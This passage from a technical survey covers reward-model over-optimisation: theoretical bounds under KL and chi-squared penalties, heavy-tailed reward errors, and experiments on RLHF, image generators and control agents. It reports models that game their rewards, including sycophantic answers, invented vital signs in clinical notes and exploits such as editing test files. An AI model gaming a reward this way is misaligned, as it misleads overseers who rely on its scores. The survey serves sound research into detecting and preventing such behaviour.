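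The bound holds for any proxy used to produce p, but only if very high gold rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. If they are more common, gold reward can increase more at the same divergence. Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy cause a separate problem for KL penalties.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a second limit, set by the number of human comparisons, M. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about the others, so choosing among those gives no expected gain. The best strategy can do no better than pick the highest-reward response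 among the relevant ones that someone has compared. For a KL budget of K, this gives

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

If pM = 1,000, the data limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and a thousand times as much data raises it to 5.4. Comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses reveals their full ranking and provably achieves a gain of the same order as the limit. If the labels contain random errors, the gain still grows at the same rate, but with a smaller guaranteed constant.

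They conclude that the KL budget should grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget forgoes some possible improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify a budget about 2.3 nats larger. Developers can use this rule to decide how fast to increase the budget, but its starting level depends on p, which they do not know.

The theorem doesn't imply that gold reward falls beyond this budget. The proxy in its proof is the average gold reward given all the data, and optimising that average never lowers expected gold reward. In this model, extra KL simply has no benefit. Gold reward declines in real systems because their reward models have errors that an ideal average would not have.

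Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to compare responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It compared 300 separate pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, or 300,000 pairs in total. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 comparisons and the full set. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimised against the proxies in two ways, best-of-n and an exponential tilt of the sampled responses. They recorded the highest mean gold reward for each amount of data.

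A straight line in √ln M fitted these peaks well. The table gives R², the share of variation explained, for four of the settings that used a tilt:

| Proxy | Labels | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

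Best-of-n gave similar results. The abstract reports an R² of 97% to 99%, but this range applies only to exact labels. With noisy labels, where about a third of the preferences were reversed at random, R² was around 95% or 96%.

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √ln M and ln M, which are almost linear functions of each other over this range. The difference in fit was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but not for the smallest one. The fits are to the height of the peak, so they don't test whether the best KL budget grows with ln M.

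The theory describes the experiment less directly than the close fit suggests. In the theory, a response that nobody has compared offers no expected gain. In the experiment, all 128 test prompts were new, so every gain came from the network's ability to generalise to unseen responses. The parameter p roughly represents this ability. Aouad and colleagues also checked four prompts and found that their gold scores were not quite normally distributed. They leave tests with human preferences and trained language models to future work.

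A fixed dataset becomes less useful as the model moves away from the responses in it, so many developers collect new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit, assuming that α and γ stay constant and that distances add up. If a run covers distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its final gold reward is γ·d·ln k higher than with a single stage. The second stage adds 0.69·γ·d, but the fourth adds only 0.29·γ·d.

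Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four stages of RLHF with a small Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased from stage to stage, but a little remained after the fourth. For most methods, gold reward improved little after the third stage. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected up to that stage worked much better than using only the latest ones.

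### Image generators

Image researchers seldom plot gold reward against KL, which takes a lot of computation for their models. They usually track other scores during training. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. HPS predicts human preferences, Grounding DINO detects objects, and ORM is a language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt.

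Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered aesthetic and preference scores. Training on HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered prompt-matching scores, and its metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. HPS led to oversaturated colours, while the other two rewards led to plain scenes centred on one object. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO only partly solved the problem. *NormGuard* (2026) also lists over-sharpening and unnatural lighting as typical results of optimising preference scores.

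A drop in another automatic score is weak evidence of over-optimisation, since that score may be flawed too. Hong and colleagues also tested the reward models more directly, using 202 pairs of images in which people had found visible defects, such as duplicated limbs, in only one image. Each model got full credit for scoring the clean image higher and half credit for a tie:

| Reward model | Accuracy |
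|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| ORM | 56% |
| HPS | 53% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| MANIQA | 39% |

With this many pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from guessing. The last two models tended to score the defective image higher. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in most pairs. Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward, a detector tuned with about 200 labelled images, which reached 80%.

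Despite the defects, training on HPS raised the realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding ArtifactReward raised it further to 0.58 but reduced the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

Evidence on KL penalties for image models is mixed. *PRDP* (2024) optimised Stable Diffusion 1.4 for an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, and evaluated the images with two separate metrics, HPSv2 and PickScore. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the images matched their prompts less well, as they did under DDPO, an earlier method without a KL penalty. With β = 10, the aesthetic score rose significantly and the images still matched their prompts. A strong penalty can therefore help, but this result doesn't show that it works better than stopping training earlier. In *GARDO* (2025), a GRPO method with a KL penalty still over-optimised HPSv2 on the 12-billion-parameter model Flux.1-dev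 and added unwanted details to the images.

Some researchers compare methods at equal proxy reward, so that a method cannot look safer just because it optimised less. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared methods at an aesthetic score of about 7, where two earlier methods, AlignProp and DDPO, produced images with very similar styles, backgrounds and lighting. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also fixed the aesthetic score and compared methods on 12 other metrics. Such comparisons show which method does less damage at the same proxy reward, but not where gold reward starts to fall.

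Human evaluations of image training can be very small. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), one of the paper's authors judged images for 30 prompts. If two methods are equally good, a test of that size has a standard error of 9 percentage points, before allowing for any bias in the judge.

Human data for training reward models are far more plentiful. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes between images from more than 100 generators. Its developers still added a separate penalty for reward hacking they had observed. If the √ln M rule carried over to images, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 5 million would raise the achievable gain by only about 11%, so it is not surprising that other safeguards were still needed.

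### How far a gold model can stand in for people

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared simulated judges with human ones by training language models on feedback from each. With human feedback, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the preferences and judged the results, the win rate did not fall. This judge also rated best-of-1,024 much higher than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO, with a win rate of 55% to 51%.

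GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), so its average accuracy does not explain the difference. But its labels were much more consistent, with an individual label differing from the majority of three 10% of the time, compared with 35% for humans. Consistent labels are easier to learn, so they produce a more accurate reward model that is harder to exploit.

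The over-optimisation returned when the researchers used 13 simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the labels at random, which halves the average margin between the preferred and rejected response. With these changes, the simulation also ranked training methods almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A simulated judge can therefore be a poor guide to how long to train even if it ranks methods well.

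Gao and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues in their main experiment, used perfectly consistent labels. Gao and colleagues still saw gold reward fall, so over-optimisation can occur without label noise. With human labels, gold reward would probably peak earlier for the same amount of data. The general shape of their curves is more likely to hold for human labels than the exact KL at which gold reward peaks.

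A gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues give sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a long answer about potholes, which scored 0.55. One question is weak evidence about average accuracy, but here further optimisation raised the gold score while replacing the right answer with a worse one. If the proxy and the gold model share such errors, as models with similar training may, the experiment counts them as improvements and underestimates over-optimisation.

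Human judges do not fully solve this problem, because they can only reward what they notice. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

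## When staying near the reference protects against a wrong reward

A limit on KL divergence from the reference model restricts how much training can increase true value, but it doesn't always restrict how much training can exploit errors in the reward. Whether it does depends on how quickly errors become rarer under the reference model as they get larger, and on whether the errors are related to true value.

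### Independent errors with light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward of an output into U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Suppose that V and X are independent under the reference model. The penalised optimum weights each output by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The model therefore reaches the same true value as if it had been trained on V with the same β, so weakening the penalty always increases the true value.

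The errors still use up divergence. If V and X are both normal with standard deviation 1, training at β = 0.5 produces a divergence of 4 nats from the reference, half of which only increases the error.

Kwa and colleagues prove that true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if V has no upper limit and both V and the error X have light tails. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light otherwise. The theorem needs slightly thinner tails than this definition requires. If errors exceed t with probability e^(−t), which counts as light, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite for β ≤ 1, and the penalised objective has no maximum. Normally distributed errors avoid this problem at every β.

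### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can gain as much proxy reward as it likes while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Choose a large t and raise the share of outputs with errors above t to a = 10/t, keeping the proportions within each group as they were. Errors above t average 1.5t, so the mean error rises by about (10/t)·1.5t = 15, whatever t is. The divergence is

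KL = a·ln(a·t³) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − 1/t³)).

| t | Share of extreme outputs | Rise in mean error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

The extreme outputs become vastly more probable, but their contribution to KL is only the logarithm of that increase multiplied by their share of the probability, which shrinks like 1/t. We can make the reward as large as we like by replacing 10 with a larger number, so the penalised objective has no maximum at any β. True value hardly changes. If V is normal, the square-root bound on gains allows it to rise by at most 0.07 standard deviations at 0.0024 nats. But with an error tail of e^(−t), the same shift raises the mean error by 10 and adds about 10 nats of KL, however large t is.

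Such a policy exists, but training may not find it. At t = 100,000 the reference produces an extreme output once in 10¹⁵ samples, and a reward that large would stand out in the logs. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, perhaps with some true value. They worry more about runs that hold the divergence at a target. Once such a run reaches the target, making rare errors more extreme can raise the proxy reward with less divergence than improving ordinary outputs would.

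Kwa and colleagues find the same problem when outputs are selected for having a proxy reward above a threshold, without a KL penalty. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the selected outputs become no better than average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling-7B-alpha with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the plots did not show whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense.

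They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts, but its log probability was about −1,340. A model that produced it 1% of the time would gain only 0.02 in reward while diverging from the reference by 13.4 nats. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million samples would result in the same divergence.

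This is good evidence that these two models are hard to exploit in this way, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. A sample of 16,000 can easily miss errors that occur once in a million texts, and a stronger search might find better sequences. The tests also measured the reward, not its error, although the reward could be light-tailed with a heavy-tailed error only if the true value cancelled the error almost exactly.

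The theorem never strictly applies to a model with a limited output length, because such a model can write only finitely many texts and its reward is therefore bounded. But a bound helps only if it is small. If errors cannot exceed 1, a policy that exploits them 1% of the time gains at most 0.01, but a bound of a million would leave the table above almost unchanged for t up to 100,000. Developers can clip rewards to a narrow range, which works well unless true value itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its reward were clipped.

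The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Rewards in the four-output example never exceed 2.5, but training still ends on the worst output when D's score is a mistake. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall with ordinary reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the reward models' errors depended on true value.

Even errors that average zero at every level of true value can cause trouble. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The highest proxy rewards then all come from the noisy middle range, so selecting for them cannot push true value above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but outputs near the top of the range pass a high threshold most easily, so it should be 1.)

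### Stricter limits on probability ratios

The heavy-tailed policy works by making a few outputs far more probable than they are under the reference, so a direct remedy is to cap that increase. If no output can become more than m times as probable as under the reference, any harm the reference causes can become at most m times as frequent, however wrong the reward is. Quantilisers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, get the highest proxy reward under such a cap by sampling from the top 1/m of the reference's outputs.

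If the reference produces a dangerous output once in a million samples, a quantiliser with m = 1,000 can produce it at most 0.1% of the time. This quantiliser has a KL divergence of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, but a KL limit of 6.9 nats alone would allow the dangerous output to appear 55% of the time. The drawback is that the quantiliser caps good outputs too, so a correct solution that starts at one in a million also can't exceed 0.1%.

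Limiting the chi-squared divergence is a softer constraint of the same kind. This divergence is the average of p(x)/q(x) under the fine-tuned model, minus 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. For the heavy-tailed policy, chi-squared divergence grows from about 100,000 at t = 1,000 to 10 million at t = 100,000, while KL divergence falls toward zero.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives the sharpest form of the resulting guarantee, which is that the gain in true value differs from the gain in proxy reward by at most σ·√χ². Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors under the reference, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference. The bound follows from writing the difference as the average of (p/q − 1)·(X − E[X]) under q, where p is the policy, q is the reference and X is the error, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.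 Any proxy gain beyond σ·√χ² must therefore be real. The guarantee holds only if the errors have finite variance. With an error tail of 1/t^1.5, even the chi-squared divergence of the heavy-tailed policy would shrink to zero.

With a penalty of (λ/2)·χ², the optimal probability of each output is its reference probability multiplied by 1 + (r(x) − E[r])/λ, where r is the proxy reward and E[r] is its mean under the reference. This formula holds until λ is so small that some probabilities reach zero. Within that range, mean true value changes by exactly Cov(proxy, true)/λ, so optimising any proxy that correlates positively with true value under the reference increases it. A KL penalty guarantees this only for the first small step, because the covariance changes as the model moves away from the reference.

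The four-output example shows how the limits compare when D's high score is a mistake. Each row uses the setting with the highest gold reward:

| Limit | A | B | C | D | Mean gold reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| Chi-squared, λ = 0.95 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Ratio cap, m = 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.64 |

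The stricter limits do better mostly by removing A and B, whose low scores are accurate, rather than by keeping D much rarer. This reduces variety. If the reward had underrated A instead of overrating D, removing low-scoring outputs would have eliminated a good one.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply chi-squared divergence to language models that learn from a fixed set of human comparisons. They change one line of DPO, replacing the implied reward β·ln(p/q) with β·(p/q + ln(p/q)). If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal model gives an output at most about 1 + R/β times its probability under the reference, compared with up to e^(R/β) times under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

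Their guarantee limits how far the trained model's true reward can fall below that of any alternative model. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the gap is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the alternative's average of p/q. The trained model therefore does nearly as well as any model whose outputs the data cover well. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends instead on the worst-covered model that the network could represent.

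The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimum, and the best β depends on quantities that nobody can measure. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. In long texts, small changes at each token multiply into a huge ratio for the whole text, so a chi-squared penalty can be enormous even for a harmless change of style. Huang and colleagues limit this problem by clipping the implied rewards.

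Experiments give chi-squared divergence less support than the theory does. Bakshi and Bose studied simulated robots that sample 256 plans around a policy copied from demonstrations, score them with a learned reward model, and execute a weighted average of the plans. Exponential weights correspond to a KL penalty and linear weights to a chi-squared penalty. Within each task, true performance plotted against √KL followed nearly the same curve for both weightings, so the chi-squared weights helped mainly by keeping the robots closer to the copied policy. A stronger KL penalty might have done about as well.

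### Penalties on the states an agent visits

When an agent acts repeatedly, small changes in its choices can add up and lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that doses insulin for a simulated diabetic. A proxy reward that counts the cost of insulin favours slightly smaller doses. Each dose stays close to what the reference policy would give, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

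They therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions that a policy visits. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and G the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

(G − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees some true gain. The proxy gain G cannot exceed √χ², which is 1 here, so the guaranteed true gain is at most 0.5 standard deviations. An agent may not reach even that, because it cannot choose freely which states it visits. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore claim only that the penalty can prevent a loss. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

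The table shows median true reward over five seeds, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
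| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Occupancy penalties clearly helped in glucose control and the grid. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the occupancy and action penalties are the same, and the difference between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the variation between seeds. The results therefore matter more for agents that take many steps than for ordinary chat training. Occupancy penalties need an extra network, trained alongside the agent, to distinguish the agent's states from the reference's. Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which developers don't have.

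A penalty can also fail because the intended behaviour is far from the reference. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (June 2026) tested this with three policies in each of four small grid worlds. The reference was a frozen policy trained in a safe version of the world, the hacking policy was trained on the faulty reward, and the intended policy was trained on the true reward. They asked whether any positive penalty weight would give the intended policy a higher penalised score than the other two.

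The penalty weight has to be small enough for the intended policy to score higher than the frozen one, but large enough for it to score higher than the hacking one. Suppose the frozen policy earns an observed reward of 10, the intended policy earns 12 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy earns 20 at a divergence of 4. The intended policy then beats the frozen one only if the weight is below 1, and beats the hacking one only if the weight is above 4, so no weight meets both conditions.

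These are the percentages of ten seeds in which a suitable weight existed. The policies chose actions either by a softmax over their estimated values or by taking the best action with occasional random ones:

| Choice of action | Penalty on occupancy | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
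| Mostly best | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly best | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear to earn ten times as much as diamonds, no penalty weight worked in any seed. This test is strict because the penalty must select one particular policy. Laidlaw and colleagues required only an improvement on the reference, and a compromise between the frozen and intended policies might have passed that easier test.

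Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no reference policy. When an observed reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicts, their method simulates further training with and without that experience. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the agent's return according to its current estimates. The method roughly matched training on the true reward in all seven tasks, but it needs initial data free of reward hacking. Freezing a reward model fitted to such data did as well in five of the seven.

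### Exploits that score the same as honest answers

At the optimum under a KL penalty, two outputs with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. An exploit that passes the verifier therefore becomes neither more nor less common relative to the correct answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) compare training in practice with this baseline in *Wrong the Same Way*.

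One experiment used a tiny transformer trained on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so that every probability could be calculated exactly. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. Before training, the wrong answer held an average of 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers. At the penalised optimum, this hack fraction stays the same for every penalty strength β, so even a vanishingly weak penalty would leave accuracy at about 87%.

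Actual training moved the hack fraction in both directions, depending on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. These are the average changes over ten seeds:

| Training | Accepted on one problem | Accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, selected learning rate | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Adam, three times that rate | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −0.10 | +0.66 |

The difference comes from shared parameters. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on other problems too, while training on a problem where it is rejected makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that accepted an answer no longer mattered. Whether an answer becomes more or less common is harder to predict than the effect of how many problems accept it. At the two highest learning rates with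 Adam, even answers accepted on a single problem became more common, and at the selected rate the rise for answers accepted on every problem was within the margin of error.

A KL penalty pulls the hack fraction back toward its starting value, which can be harmful. When the reward accepted wrong answers on one problem, raising β to 0.3 cancelled a beneficial decline in the hack fraction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the reference has a better mix of honest answers and exploits than training would reach without it.

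Fixing the verifier can help more, depending on which mistakes developers fix. Li and colleagues started from a model with both kinds of wrong answer and compared two repairs that removed equally many errors from the verifier. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the universally accepted answer and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's own score was at least 97.3% in every case, so it didn't reveal the loss of accuracy.

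The network has only about 100,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers during its initial training. In a large language model, an exploit that works everywhere is more likely to be a habit, such as editing the test file, than the same string every time. The experiment makes it plausible that such habits are the most dangerous exploits, but nobody has measured the effect in a model that large.

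### Improving the reward

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. Where they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so developers can subtract a measure of disagreement from the average score. Bakshi and Bose tested this by subtracting one standard deviation across five models, a rule that Coste and colleagues had used for language models. In one task a robot arm had to open a drawer, and the copied policy scored 898 without any planning:

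| Reward model's training data | Planning method | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 simulated comparisons | One model | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| | Cautious ensemble | 801 | 10 of 10 |
| 300 human comparisons | One model | 216 | 0 of 20 |
| | Cautious ensemble | 261 | 1 of 10 |

The ensemble helped a lot with simulated labels but hardly at all with human ones. Models trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes, and the true spread of errors was up to 2.8 times what their disagreement indicated. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal the problem either. The model trained on human labels got 97% of them right, the best of any model tested. But the human judges had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call, and the planner had to rank pairs like those.

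Bakshi and Bose also estimated the errors directly by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans by true return, and used the result to set the strength of a chi-squared penalty. The drawer then opened in all 50 runs with simulated labels, at an average return of 840, but with human labels the rule allowed no optimisation at all. The robot avoided disaster but did slightly worse than if it had never planned, as tends to happen with a worst-case guarantee.

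Collecting new labels on what the optimiser produced was more useful. With the total kept at 500 simulated comparisons, taking half of them from the planner's own attempts raised the return from 504 to 834. Adding the cautious ensemble raised it to 975, above the copied policy's return. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on fresh samples has similar benefits for language models. However, each round needs new labels and another training run.

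If labels are scarce, samples from the original model may miss the errors that matter. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose choosing which outputs to label by envelope sampling in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They start from a judge, such as a language model that scores outputs, and consider all rewards within a certain distance of its scores. Each of these rewards has its own penalised optimum. The envelope gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability it has under any of these optima, so it covers the outputs that the corrected judge might later favour.

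The reason for this choice is a bound on regret, the shortfall in the penalised objective compared with training on the true reward. For a tilt of strength s, regret is at most

(s/2)·C·(variance of the corrected judge's errors on the labelled distribution),

where C is the largest factor by which any of the possible optima exceeds the labelling distribution. The envelope makes the worst-case C as small as possible. In practice, developers can first optimise the model against the uncorrected judge, sample from it, and reject some of the common outputs so that rare ones make up more of the set.

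One experiment used trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong belief. The model initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising against the judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%. The same number of labels on answers drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Collecting a label for all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

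The second experiment was closer to real use. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes, and its judge gave higher scores to notes with many vital signs, including invented ones. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. With ordinary samples, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. With envelope samples, the share was 1.0% and quality was 0.658, so the method prevented the damage but barely improved the notes. A language model scored the quality, and physicians might have judged the notes differently.

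The theory also assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge's scores, which developers usually cannot check. If the judge is wrong by more than that, the envelope may give too little probability to the outputs where the judge's errors are largest.
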